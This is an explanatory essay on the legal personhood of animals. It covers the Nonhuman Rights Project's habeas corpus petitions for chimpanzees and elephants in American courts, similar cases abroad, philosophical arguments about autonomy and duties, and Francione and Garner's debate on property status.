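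| Mari and Vaigai, elephants | Hawaii Supreme Court, argued November 2026 | No decision yet | The appeal court below had held that elephants are not persons |

In New York, the Supreme Court is a trial court and the Court of Appeals is the highest court. The Appellate Division, which has four regional departments, comes between them.

Tommy, a chimpanzee, lived in a small cage on a used-trailer lot in Gloversville, and Kiko, another chimpanzee, lived in a cement building in Niagara Falls. The trial judges refused to sign an order to show cause for either of them, so their owners never had to justify confining them. When the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) appealed, the Third Department held that Tommy could not have legal rights because he could not bear legal duties. The Fourth Department did not decide that question in Kiko's case. It ruled against the NhRP because the petition sought to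 transfer Kiko to another facility, not to release him.

The NhRP then filed new petitions in Manhattan for both chimpanzees, with more evidence, and lost again in 2017. The Court of Appeals refused to hear the case in 2018. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the refusal but wrote separately that the lower courts' reasoning troubled him. By then Tommy's owner said he had given Tommy to the DeYoung Family Zoo in Michigan. The NhRP later petitioned for other chimpanzees at that zoo.

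### Why an order to show cause is not a finding of personhood

In April 2015 Barbara Jaffe, a Manhattan judge, ordered Stony Brook University to explain why it was detaining Hercules and Leo, two young chimpanzees it was using to study how primates move. The order was headed as an order to show cause and a writ of habeas corpus, and newspapers reported that a court had recognised two chimpanzees as legal persons. A day later Jaffe crossed out the words "writ of habeas corpus". News Sniffer's copy of a news report from that week, *Chimpanzees granted petition to hear 'legal persons' status in court*, explains that she had not meant to imply that the chimpanzees were persons.

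The NhRP had argued that under New York law only a legal person could have such an order, so by signing it Jaffe must have accepted that Hercules and Leo were persons. This was a poor argument, because Jaffe had signed after hearing only one side and the NhRP still had to prove its case. The order worked like a summons in an ordinary lawsuit, which requires the defendant to answer but doesn't mean that the plaintiff has a good claim. The NhRP's own petition had also told Jaffe that she could sign without deciding whether the chimpanzees were persons.

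The order's one practical effect was that the university had to argue its side in court, on 27 May 2015. Earlier judges had turned the NhRP away without hearing from the people who held the chimpanzees. Steven Wise celebrated Jaffe's handling of the case in a post called *That's One Small Step for a Judge, One Giant Leap*. But she denied the petition that July because the Third Department's ruling on Tommy bound her, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. Hercules and Leo reached a sanctuary in Georgia in 2018, when the research centre that owned them retired them without a court order.

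In October 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project filed a habeas corpus petition for five African elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo: Angeline, Savanna, Tasha, Victoria and Zuri. Less than a week earlier, the zoo had announced that it would move Victoria and Zuri to its breeding centre. CBS News' *Animal rights group sues Pittsburgh Zoo & Aquarium, demands release of elephants* reported that the group also wanted a court to stop the move.

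On 13 January 2026, Judge Mary McGinley signed two orders. One set a date to hear the zoo's request to dismiss the case, and the other required the zoo to justify keeping the elephants, but only if that request failed. Writing for the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), Holt (2026) presented this in *Judge Issues Pennsylvania's First Habeas Corpus Order for Nonhuman Animals* as a historic ruling, the third such order for an animal in American history. McGinley dismissed the petition on 12 February, so the zoo never had to justify keeping the elephants. In a press release that day, the NhRP announced that it would appeal to the state's Superior Court (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2026).

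### Happy

Happy was an Asian elephant who arrived at the Bronx Zoo in 1977. In 2005 she stood before a mirror and repeatedly touched an X that researchers had painted above her eye, which suggested she recognised herself. Her last companion died the next year. According to the Associated Press's *Happy, who taught researchers that elephants can recognize themselves, is euthanized* (2026), the zoo then kept her apart from its two other elephants because it worried they would not get along, though she could see, smell and touch them over a divider.

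The NhRP petitioned for Happy, an elephant, in 2018. Its experts described the abilities of elephants in general but did not comment on Happy's own situation. The zoo's chief veterinarian stated that she was healthy and used to her surroundings, and that moving her could seriously endanger her health. The sanctuary conceded that unrelated elephants may not get on in captivity, so a move might not have given her any company. No judge resolved this dispute. The trial court dismissed the petition because animals are not persons, and the Appellate Division affirmed.

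The Court of Appeals agreed to hear the case, the first time an American state's highest court had done so for an animal claiming a right to liberty. On 14 June 2022 it ruled against Happy by five votes to two. Chief Judge DiFiore wrote that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings and that intelligence or autonomy does not qualify an animal for it. She added that the request for a transfer to a sanctuary was an implicit concession that Happy had no right to be at liberty. However, courts use the writ to take children out of bad homes, even though a three-year-old has no right to live at liberty in that sense either.

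Wilson and Judge Jenny Rivera dissented. Wilson thought the court had to decide only, at this stage, whether an elephant's confinement could ever be so cruel and so contrary to her nature that a court should examine it. If so, a trial judge would still have to hear evidence about the zoo and the sanctuary, and Happy might lose.

Fahey had voted to take the case but reached the compulsory retirement age of 70 before the court heard it, as he explained in a brief to Hawaii's Supreme Court, *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (Fahey, 2026). Even if he had stayed on the court and sided with Happy, she would have lost four to three.

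Happy stayed at the Bronx Zoo until her keepers put her down in May 2026, when she was 55. An examination afterwards showed that she had large tumours in her womb and arthritis.

### After Happy

Colorado's Supreme Court was the next state high court to hear such a case, concerning five elderly African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo in Colorado Springs. It ruled against them 6–0 on 21 January 2025. Colorado Lawyer's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025) summarises the decision as one of statutory interpretation: the state's habeas corpus law lets "persons" petition, and an elephant is not a person, however sophisticated her mind.

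The NhRP had hoped to avoid the statute by relying on the common law. As Merrill reported in *Elephants denied 'personhood' must sue to leave Colorado zoo*, the justices found no support in the common law for the group's position, which rested mainly on Fahey's separate opinion and the two dissents in Happy's case. The trial court had also found that the group had not shown that the zoo was violating any legal standard, so the elephants would have lost even if they had been able to petition.

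An owner can easily move an animal before a judge rules on a petition, as happened with Billy and Tina, the Los Angeles Zoo's last two elephants. In 2025 the zoo closed its elephant exhibit and planned to send them to a zoo in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The NhRP filed a petition to have them sent to a sanctuary instead. *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article that supports such petitions, reports that by the next morning the zoo had announced their arrival in Tulsa. The court later ruled that the petition could not have stopped the move, because habeas corpus in California is only for humans.

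The NhRP petitioned for habeas corpus on behalf of the chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. A three-judge appeal panel ruled against them unanimously in October 2025, and the state's Supreme Court declined to review the case in an unsigned order in July 2026. WKAR's *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* reports that Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented because she thought the court should explore whether the law should protect other living beings in this way, though she did not say that the chimpanzees should win. The NhRP's lawyer, Jake Davis, called her dissent a glimmer of light and said the group hoped to build on the support of the few judges who have sided with it.

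After more than a decade of petitions, the group can point to only two dissents in New York that would have let an elephant's case go forward, one in Michigan that would have let the court consider the question, and Fahey's opinion.

### Mari and Vaigai

The case that could change this concerns two female Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, both born in the wild in India. Mari, 51, has lived at the zoo since 1982, and Vaigai, about ten years younger, since 1992. They share an exhibit of about 1.5 acres with two pools. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Should Animals Have Human Rights?* (2026) notes that wild elephants walk up to ten miles a day, and that a ruling in the pair's favour would probably bind only their zoo.

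The NhRP filed its petition in 2023. A trial court dismissed it in 2024, and the Intermediate Court of Appeals affirmed in January 2026. Townhall's *Animal Rights Activists Ask Court to Treat Elephants Like Humans* (2026), a hostile account from a conservative website, reports that the courts ruled on the grounds that elephants are not persons and that Hawaii's habeas corpus statute has replaced the common-law writ. The second ground threatens the NhRP's whole strategy, because judges have much less freedom to extend a right that comes only from a statute.

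This petition emphasizes living conditions more than the first New York petitions did. It describes "boring and frustrating days" that damage the elephants' bodies and minds. One of its experts, the elephant specialist William Keith Lindsay, estimated that they can use only about 1.1 acres, including a barn. The Pittsburgh petition likewise alleged that elephants were restrained and that keepers separated mothers from calves early. The group still claims a right to liberty, but it now gives judges more reason to think that a particular animal is suffering. The zoo's director says his staff are committed to the elephants' care and give them stimulating activities.

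The Supreme Court heard the case on 9 November 2026 in a school theatre, in front of about 500 students. Davis asked the justices to declare the elephants eligible for a hearing on whether they can go free, rather than to free them (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity*). If he wins, the zoo will have to justify keeping them, and it may succeed.

Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* reports that Justice Sabrina McKenna worried about a slippery slope and said the court would need reasonable limits if it let animals use the writ. She also asked whether it would extend to octopuses, reptiles and insects. Justice Todd Eddins raised the opposite problem, according to Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă* (2026). He mentioned the Great Gazoo, an alien in *The Flintstones*,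 and asked whether an intelligent alien held captive by humans could use habeas corpus. Patricia Sendao, representing the city, replied to the petition that Hawaii's law gives certain rights to human beings and regulates animal welfare separately. The court has not announced a decision.

### Courts in other countries

In December 2014, newspapers around the world wrongly reported that Sandra, an orangutan at the Buenos Aires Zoo, had won habeas corpus. An Argentine federal criminal court had written in a very short ruling that animals hold rights, but it had sent her case to the city's courts as a possible matter of cruelty.

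Sandra won in October 2015 through an *amparo*, an Argentine lawsuit for protecting constitutional rights. Judge Elena Liberatori declared her a subject of rights, partly because the 1954 national cruelty law refers to animals as victims. She ordered the city to give Sandra suitable living conditions, so the immediate result was closer to better welfare than to freedom. The zoo closed to the public in 2016, and Sandra moved to a sanctuary in Florida in 2019.

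Habeas corpus has succeeded most clearly for Cecilia, a chimpanzee in Mendoza, Argentina. She had lived alone in a concrete enclosure since her two companions died. In November 2016, Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted a petition for her, calling her a non-human subject of rights. Mauricio reasoned that the province had no better procedure for such a case and also relied on the constitution's protection of the environment. Cecilia moved to a sanctuary in Brazil in April 2017. Kiko's petition had failed because it sought a transfer, but Mauricio evidently did not think that a transfer fell outside the writ.

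Colombia's courts ultimately denied habeas corpus to Chucho, a spectacled bear. He had spent most of his life in a forest reserve near Manizales before the authorities sent him to a zoo in the hot coastal city of Barranquilla. In July 2017 a judge of the Supreme Court's civil chamber granted him habeas corpus and ordered his return. The zoo challenged the ruling, and another chamber of the same court overturned it within weeks. In 2020 the Constitutional Court agreed that habeas corpus protects human liberty and was the wrong way to decide where a bear should live, and Chucho stayed at the zoo.

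In Pakistan, the elephant Kaavan won a move to a sanctuary through a constitutional case about conditions at his zoo rather than a habeas corpus petition. Sri Lanka had given him to Pakistan in 1985, and he had lived alone at Islamabad's zoo since his companion died in 2012. In May 2020 Athar Minallah, chief justice of the Islamabad High Court, held that animals have legal rights. He drew on Islamic teaching and on the constitutional right to life, which he thought depends on how people treat other species. He ordered the move, and Kaavan flew to Cambodia that November. Two lions from the same zoo died because workers moving them lit a fire in their enclosure to drive them out. Minallah later joined Pakistan's Supreme Court and, after leaving it, co-wrote the Los Angeles Times opinion article urging Hawaii's justices to rule for Mari and Vaigai.

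The judgment with the widest scope concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey who had lived for eighteen years in the home of Ana Burbano, a librarian in Ecuador. Keeping wild animals as pets is illegal there, so in 2019 officials seized the monkey and took her to a zoo, where she died within about a month. Burbano, who did not know that Estrellita had died, filed for habeas corpus to get her back.

In January 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court held that individual animals have rights under the country's constitution, which has given rights to nature since 2008. It found that Burbano had violated Estrellita's rights by keeping her, a wild monkey, in a house, and that the officials had violated them by taking her without considering her particular needs. The court still accepted that people may eat other animals. It told the environment ministry to write rules for handling seized animals, and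 the legislature to pass a law on animal rights.

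## The arguments for and against legal personhood for animals

The New York judges who refused to free chimpanzees and elephants did not dispute that the animals are intelligent, but they disagreed with the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) about whether intelligence is relevant to habeas corpus. The NhRP argues that an animal that can direct its own life has a right to liberty. Most of the judges thought that this right belongs only to human beings, or only to those who can have legal duties.

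### The argument from autonomy

The NhRP's argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Habeas corpus exists to protect bodily liberty.
2. Bodily liberty matters because it lets an autonomous being act on its own choices.
3. Elephants and chimpanzees are autonomous.
4. Species alone is not a good reason to deny an autonomous being this protection.
5. So elephants and chimpanzees may invoke habeas corpus.

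This is why the NhRP could admit that zoos were obeying the welfare laws without weakening its case. A man locked in a comfortable flat with good food has a complaint even if he never suffers, because he can't leave. An autonomous elephant would have the same complaint. According to Harvard Law Today's *The court simply refused to extend to Happy the elephant the opportunity*, the group argued that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, knew both that she was confined and that she would still be confined the next day.

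The NhRP claims that autonomy is enough for a right to liberty, not that it is required. A newborn baby or a woman in a coma can therefore have the same right on another ground, such as being human.

### What elephants and chimpanzees can do

Most of the evidence came from experts' affidavits, and the animals' owners barely challenged it. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Fahey (2018) summarised evidence that chimpanzees remember the past, plan for the future and make tools to catch insects. They also recognise themselves in mirrors, in photographs and on television, and show signs of depression when a member of their community dies.

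Judge Rowan Wilson reviewed the research on elephants in his dissent from DiFiore's opinion in Happy's case. In experiments at a German zoo in the 1950s, elephants learned to tell visual patterns and sounds apart and still knew the differences a year later. In 2011 researchers reported that a young elephant had rolled a plastic cube under fruit that hung out of reach and stood on the cube. Wild elephants guard their dead calves for days and handle the bones of dead relatives, though Wilson admitted that nobody knows why they handle the bones.

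The best-known study is the mirror test that Happy passed in 2005. Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss, who published the results in 2006, used a huge mirror and painted a visible mark on one side of her head and an invisible one on the other, to check that she was not just reacting to the feel of the paint. Fobar (2022) reports in *Happy the elephant is not a person, New York's highest court rules* that Happy was the first elephant to pass this test.

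However, the researchers tested only three elephants, and the other two, Maxine and Patty, did not pass. An earlier test of two elephants at another zoo had found no self-recognition, perhaps because the mirror was too small. Happy's success shows that at least one Asian elephant can recognise herself, but not how many others can. If courts made the mirror test a condition of liberty, Happy could have petitioned for release, but Patty, who lived on the other side of her fence, could not have.

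The test also measures something narrower than autonomy. Dogs usually fail it, possibly because they rely more on smell than on sight. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, has passed a version of it, but few people would conclude that a wrasse has a better claim to liberty than a dog.

Wilson relied on evidence about captivity to judge how much an elephant minds living in a zoo, because none of these abilities shows that. In videos, Happy did only five things, and only two of them, grazing and dusting herself, were normal for an elephant. The others included standing at the fence and lifting her feet, possibly because they hurt. The zoo's director had written in 2019 that Happy was "quite content".

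### Whether a person must have duties

In 2014 a New York appeal court ruled that Tommy, a chimpanzee, could not have a right to liberty because he could not have legal duties. Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, reasoned that society gives its members rights in exchange for their express or implied agreement to accept responsibilities. A chimpanzee can't take part in that exchange because he can't agree to anything or answer in court for what he does.

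Peters also cited a law dictionary that quoted the jurist John Salmond as defining a person as a being capable of "rights and duties". The NhRP checked Salmond's book and found that he had written "rights or duties", and the dictionary's editor agreed to correct the quotation. In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Wise called the requirement that a person be able to bear duties unprecedented.

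The obvious problem with requiring legal persons to be able to bear duties is that babies have rights but no duties. Fahey pointed out that people may petition for habeas corpus on behalf of a baby or a parent with dementia. Peters had anticipated the objection in a footnote, writing that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but that human beings "collectively" have this ability. DiFiore later repeated the point.

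The reply that babies belong to a species most of whose adults can bear duties shifts the question from what an individual can do to what a group can do, and it doesn't explain why a baby should get credit for the abilities of adults. The choice of group is also convenient, because other groups would give different results. A baby also belongs to the group of babies, none of whom can bear duties, and a chimpanzee belongs to the great apes, which include humans who can. The only reason to choose the species as the relevant group seems to be that species is what matters, which is why Fahey concluded that the court's reasoning came down to the fact that chimpanzees aren't human.

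Peters and DiFiore added that companies, unlike animals, have duties in exchange for their rights. DiFiore noted that even a company can't use habeas corpus, since nobody can lock one up. This is true, but it helps the NhRP by showing that a legal person need not have every right a human has. A company can be a person for contracts without having a right to habeas corpus, so an elephant could have that right without being able to make contracts.

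### Rights as membership in the human community

Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University whose articles Peters relied on, has a better answer to the problem of babies. He argues that rights belong to the human community, which depends on its members' ability to accept responsibility. Most babies will grow up to accept it, and humans who never can are still members of the community, while chimpanzees are not. Cupp thinks humans have a responsibility to protect animals, but that they should do it through welfare laws rather than by giving animals rights.

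A group of philosophers answered this kind of argument in a February 2018 brief supporting Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. Courthouse News reports that the brief cited John Locke and Immanuel Kant. The philosophers argued that social contract theory doesn't determine who counts as a person. In Locke's version, people have rights before they agree to form a government, and the agreement only makes them citizens. American law fits Locke's version better than Peters's account. In 2008, the US Supreme Court let foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay petition for habeas corpus, even though they had not joined an American social contract.

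The philosophers also argued that if personhood is based on belonging to a community, some chimpanzees belong to ours. Tommy and Kiko had spent their lives among people and depended on them for everything. Cupp could answer that the same is true of a family's goldfish, so dependence can't be enough for membership.

Cupp's more serious worry concerns people with severe intellectual disabilities. If courts begin to award rights for mental abilities, they may eventually place less value on humans who lack those abilities. DiFiore likewise thought that having judges interpret science to decide who deserves liberty would have "perilous implications". The NhRP can reply that it treats autonomy as sufficient but not necessary for the right, so including elephants would exclude nobody. This reply is logically sound, but Cupp's worry is partly a prediction about how people's attitudes would change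 over several generations, and there is little evidence about that either way.

*Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Justice Elizabeth Welch, who dissented in the Michigan case, on the scientific evidence that chimpanzees can "think, feel, love, grieve, and yearn". If rights depend on abilities, this evidence is a good reason to hear the case. But Cupp can accept that chimpanzees grieve and still deny that they belong to the human community.

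People have often drawn the boundaries of that community too narrowly. Wilson began his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo whom the Bronx Zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. He argued that Benga and Happy had both suffered greatly from confinement that broke no statute and did society little good. DiFiore called it "odious" to move from freeing slaves and abused women and children to freeing an elephant. Wilson acknowledged that racists had compared Black people to animals to justify slavery, and he discussed criticism of a PETA campaign that allegedly compared the treatment of animals with that of slaves. But he needed the history only to show that judges had extended the writ before, which doesn't require elephants to resemble slaves.

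### Judges or legislators

DiFiore's main reason for ruling against Happy was simpler than Cupp's. She wrote that habeas corpus protects human beings "because they are humans". Verdict's *New York's High Court Rejects a Habeas Corpus Petition* (2022) criticises her for stipulating this limit instead of arguing for it. Wills (2023), in *Case Commentary Nonhuman Rights Project Inc. v Breheny 2022*, similarly contrasts a majority that wanted to preserve the existing order with two dissenters who asked what fairness requires. These criticisms are a little unfair, because judges usually need a legal source before they recognise a right, and DiFiore could not find one that gave an elephant a right to liberty.

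Wilson answered that judges had often used habeas corpus to free people whom the law placed under someone else's control. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, English husbands had wide legal power over their wives. But when Catherine Marsden's husband locked her in a hayloft, a court used the writ to free her. In 1774 Lord Mansfield heard a custody dispute over six-year-old Anne Bissell. He accepted that her father had the natural right to custody but sent her to a school where both parents could visit, because he thought that would be best for her.

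Some of this history helps Happy less than Wilson suggested. Michael Lister kidnapped his wife, Lady Rawlinson, as she left church, and the judges agreed with him that a husband could normally restrain his wife. They freed her because the couple had signed a separation agreement, and Happy had no equivalent legal ground for release. Wilson also noted that *Pierson v. Post*, the old case about the fox, twice mentions the "natural liberty" of wild animals, but that phrase meant only that nobody had yet caught them. Anne Bissell's case supports Happy's better, because Mansfield put Anne's interests ahead of her father's acknowledged right.

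DiFiore thought that any new right to liberty for elephants should come from the legislature. Wilson replied that New York's judges have often changed the common law themselves, and that it would never change if every judge refused to go first. In 1881 they abandoned the old rule that stealing a dog was not larceny. In 1916 they let a driver sue a car manufacturer over a defective wheel even though he had not bought the car from it directly.

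But legislators can overrule judges who go too far in a case about car wheels. New York's legislators can't narrow habeas corpus, as both DiFiore and Wilson accepted, so a mistaken extension of the writ would be much harder to correct. The NhRP likes this limit because it protects a victory from politicians, but it also gives judges a reason to be cautious.

Unlike a court, a legislature can also choose which species to protect and give zoos, say, ten years to prepare. New York's legislature had already considered captive elephants in 2017, when it banned them from entertainment acts but exempted accredited zoos. Animals can't vote, but political campaigns on their behalf sometimes succeed. California voters easily passed Proposition 12, which sets space requirements for farm animals, while lawsuits on behalf of elephants have been far less successful.

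The case for leaving the matter to legislators is weaker when the question is whether one elephant would be better off elsewhere. The zoo's experts and the NhRP's experts disagreed about whether Happy would be, and trial judges routinely settle disagreements between experts.

### Where the line would fall

If Happy can petition for her freedom, other animals might be able to as well. DiFiore warned that a ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership. She asked about dogs, cows, pigs and chickens, and noted that people routinely keep some of them in much tighter confinement than the Bronx Zoo's elephants. In the Hawaii case about the elephants Mari and Vaigai, the city's lawyer also predicted similar claims in many other situations, according to Antena 3.

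Wilson thought fears of a flood of habeas corpus petitions were preposterous. Thousands of people were slaves in England when Lord Mansfield freed James Somerset, but in the following year only two won their freedom in habeas cases, both through settlements. So small a number is not a very reassuring argument for the writ, and Wilson also asked whether anyone would now regret a flood of petitions from slaves.

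He also argued that domestic animals could not win, because people have bred them over many generations to live in confinement. DiFiore was right to reject this distinction between domestic and wild animals. Breeders have made hens lay far more eggs than their wild ancestors did, but a hen in a battery cage still looks for somewhere to nest. If confinement still frustrates her needs, it is hard to see why her breeding should weaken her legal claim.

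Finally, Wilson said that common-law judges are good at limiting how far a legal change goes. His example was New York's rule that only immediate family may claim damages for the distress of seeing someone die. Three years later, a Brooklyn judge extended that rule to cover the death of a dachshund named Duke.

Wilson's test for deciding whether an animal should go free would protect farms. A judge would weigh the value of releasing the animal against the value of confining it, including the value to its captor and to society. Wilson thought that confining Happy had little value because the zoo had already decided to end its elephant programme, but a judge would probably find more value in confining pigs to produce pork. The test would let courts limit the right to liberty, but it makes that right look much like the unnecessary suffering test, under which human purposes usually prevail. DiFiore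 pointed out that such balancing would do little to end the subjugation the petitioners object to.

Judge Jenny Rivera's dissent puts less weight on the benefits and drawbacks. Newsday quotes her as writing that Happy's captivity was "inherently unjust", and BioEdge quotes her reason, that the zoo prevented Happy from living as a "self-determinative, autonomous elephant in the wild". Since Rivera did not limit the right by weighing benefits, its limits have to come from autonomy itself. DiFiore objected that Rivera never defined autonomy and that the term could apply to a vast number of species.

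*Stopping the Slippery Slope* (2025), a commentary on Happy's case, argues that Ecuador's Constitutional Court could accept animal rights in the case of Estrellita, a woolly monkey, because it had a workable test for limiting them. It argues that the same test could have helped Happy. The Ecuadorian judges tied an animal's rights to the needs of its species and allowed for natural relations between species, such as predation. This test is sensible for monkeys, but if predation is what permits people to eat animals, it would justify hunting a pig more easily than keeping one in a crate.

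### Whether a sanctuary is another cage

In Happy's case, DiFiore objected that the NhRP wanted a transfer to a sanctuary and not immediate release. An earlier appeal court had raised the same objection in Tommy and Kiko's case.

Fahey thought the earlier court had misread its own precedent. Under the case it cited, a prisoner cannot use habeas corpus to move within an institution but can use it to seek a transfer to a different kind of institution. A primate sanctuary differs from a cage in a warehouse. Wilson found support in much older cases. In 1724, English judges used the writ to move ten-year-old Frances Howland from one guardian to another, although she was very unwilling to go.

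The legal objection is therefore weak, but there is also a philosophical one. The NhRP says that confinement itself violates an autonomous animal's right, however good the conditions. If so, a sanctuary violates it too. The NhRP's *Lamenting a loss for Happy as we celebrate supportive dissents* approvingly quotes Rivera's line that "a gilded cage is still a cage", but the NhRP seems to have overlooked that the same could be said of a sanctuary.

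The best reply is that liberty comes in degrees. Happy had an enclosure of about one acre, and the largest American elephant sanctuary, in Tennessee, has about 3,000 acres. Nobody could safely return her to the forest after more than forty years in a zoo, so a sanctuary was the most freedom she could have. But a judge who accepts this reply is deciding how much space and company she should have, which is a question about welfare rather than about whether she is free or confined.

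### A captive alien and a laboratory mouse

At the Hawaii hearing, Justice Todd Eddins brought up The Great Gazoo, a captive alien who is not human but could understand the law, keep a promise and argue his own case. Gazoo is a good test of the different rules for legal personhood because he has these abilities without being human. A mouse is a useful opposite case because it has none of them.

| Who may invoke the writ | Human baby | Captive alien | Elephant | Mouse |
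|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human beings only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Any individual who can bear duties | No | Yes | No | No |
| Any member of a species that can generally bear duties | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Any human being, and any animal or alien that acts on its own thoughts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Any being whose confinement does more harm than good | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |

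Under the humans-only rule that DiFiore adopted, a judge would have to turn Gazoo away even if he argued brilliantly for his release. Very few people would accept that. A defender of the rule might say that Gazoo doesn't exist and that judges or legislators would surely extend the writ to him if he did. But if they should extend it to him, then being human is not the reason people have a right to liberty.

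A judge who would free the alien Gazoo because he can accept legal duties could still refuse to free an elephant, which can't. Under the rule that accounts for both the baby and Gazoo, a being qualifies for personhood if it belongs to a species whose members can generally bear duties. But the rule's defenders would have to explain why a baby should benefit from what other members of its species can do.

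The autonomy rule has the opposite difficulty. The elephant experts called an animal autonomous if it acts on internal thought and not just by reflex, and rodents seem to meet this definition. If a rat learns to press a lever for food, and then learns elsewhere that the food makes it ill, it presses the lever less the next time, even before it gets any more of the food. Mice behave similarly. The animal apparently remembers which food the lever delivers and no longer wants that food, which is more than a reflex. Under this definition, millions of rats and mice in American laboratories could petition for their liberty.

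A stricter definition might exclude the mouse. The philosophers who supported Tommy and Kiko pointed Fahey to research that describes autonomous actions as intentional, adequately informed and free of controlling influences. A mouse choosing between two levers does not obviously fail this test either. The NhRP could also require self-awareness, but it would then need better evidence about elephants than the success of one elephant out of three.

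Fahey preferred to see humans and other animals on a continuum, and he didn't want the right to liberty to be a yes-or-no question. On this view, a mouse might have a weak claim to liberty and an elephant a strong one. The view is plausible as moral philosophy, but it loses much of the simplicity of the NhRP's argument, because a judge would have to decide how strong each animal's claim is and which human interests can outweigh it.

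### The objection from animal advocates

Some people who want much stronger protection for animals dislike the argument from autonomy because it favors animals that resemble humans. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, calls this the "So Like Us" approach. She supported Happy's petition, but on different grounds. In a passage Wilson quoted, she argues that each creature deserves consideration for what it is and for the form of life it leads. Francione, who thinks sentience alone should be enough to rule out owning an animal, has made a similar criticism of arguments that depend on animals having humanlike minds.

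Much of the objection to basing animals' right to liberty on unusual intelligence rests on how few animals would qualify. American zoos hold a few hundred elephants, while American farmers send billions of chickens to slaughter each year. A chicken can suffer without recognising itself in a mirror or mourning its dead relatives. If courts require unusual intelligence, they may free a few elephants but give people a new reason to disregard the suffering of chickens.

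The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) could reply that it has to start with the animals judges are most likely to free, since a judge who refuses to free an elephant would certainly refuse to free a hen. A single victory would at least establish that an animal can have a right to liberty. Lawyers could then argue about which other species deserve it.

Wilson's dissent is one of the most sympathetic opinions that any American judge has written about an animal, but it gives reason to doubt that legal personhood would extend easily from Happy to other animals. He quoted Jeremy Bentham's remark that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. But when he had to explain why a victory for Happy would not help other animals, he relied on her intelligence and on how unusual elephants are. He wrote that the answer for household pets, and for many animals in medical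 research, would be "entirely different".

Whether a victory for Happy the elephant would help hens therefore depends on the court's reasons. Lawyers for a caged hen could use a ruling that Happy suffered from having too little space and no company. They could do much less with a ruling that she deserved her freedom because she is one of the few animals that can recognise themselves in a mirror.

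## Whether property status explains weak protection, and what could replace it

Gary Francione thinks welfare laws do so little for animals because animals are property. If he is right, courts and legislators can't do much for a pig while somebody owns her. Robert Garner, a British political scientist, thinks politics matters more, because the industries that use animals have influence and most voters have other priorities. Reformers need to know who is right because they have to choose between campaigning against narrow crates and against ownership.

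### Francione's argument

Francione's case against legal welfarism, the regulation of how people treat animals they still own, has five steps.

1. An owner has a legal right to use her property. The animal, as a legal thing, has no right to set against hers.
2. When their interests conflict, judges and legislators take the use itself for granted, whether it is food, research or entertainment. They ask only whether a particular harm is necessary for that use.
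3. They mostly leave the answer to the people who use animals, assuming that owners know how to get value from their property and won't damage it for nothing.
4. The animal's interest therefore prevails only when the harm serves no accepted use.
5. So welfare laws can stop sadism and waste, but they can't end the uses themselves.

American farmers commonly castrate piglets without painkillers. A teenager who did the same for fun would cause the same pain, but only the teenager would be likely to face a cruelty charge. This is why Francione calls the balancing of human and animal interests an illusion. He adds that scientists and farmers defend their methods by saying that abused animals would not produce valid data or good meat. Even if that is true, it supports only as much care as the use requires, and a hen can lay plenty of eggs in a cage where she can't spread her wings.

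The argument fits American law better than English law. The customary-practice exemptions in many American states do almost exactly what the third step describes. But Francione gives dehorning as an example of a painful practice that courts will call necessary, and he also quotes Lord Coleridge's judgment in the English case *Ford v. Wiley*. Coleridge ruled against a farmer for dehorning his own cattle and refused to treat profit as necessity. Judges can therefore reject a profitable practice even when the defendant owns the animals. Francione could correctly answer that Coleridge never questioned whether people should raise cattle for beef.

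Francione supports some reforms short of abolition. He distinguishes animal interests that people may not override for any benefit, which he calls non-tradable, from those that people may override whenever they would gain enough. He would support a ban on using animals to test weapons or study drug addiction, because it would protect the animals even if the experiments were useful. He opposes relying on laws that only require bigger laboratory cages. Writing in 1996, he saw no evidence that such laws lead to the end of animal use, and he suspected that they reassure people who might otherwise object to it.

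However, bans are often hard to distinguish from regulations. California's Proposition 12 requires 24 square feet for each breeding pig. One could describe this as a ban on narrow crates, which protects the pig no matter how much money the crates save, or as a rule about pen size.

### Garner's reply

Garner argues in *Political Ideology and the Legal Status of Animals* (2002) that ending animals' property status would not be enough to protect them, and that legislators can protect them fairly well without ending it.

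He points out that people hunt and kill wild animals that nobody owns. Ownership sometimes protects animals. Britain's main anti-cruelty statute, passed in 1911, protected wild animals only if they were captive, and Parliament did not close the gap until 1996. The League Against Cruel Sports, a British campaign group, bought about 2,000 acres in the west of England to keep hunters out, and its property rights made the deer there safer.

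Garner also doubts that formally granting animals rights would achieve much. The Soviet constitution gave citizens many rights that the government ignored. On a factory farm, it may be unclear who has violated a pig's rights, since the farmhand, the owner, the crate manufacturer, the supermarket and the customer all play a part. And if people ever respected animals enough to abolish ownership, they would already have stopped most of the exploitation. Francione partly agrees, writing that property status will end only when a large section of society changes its mind. But if attitudes have to change first, that change would cause much of the improvement in how animals are treated, and abolition would mainly make the improvement secure.

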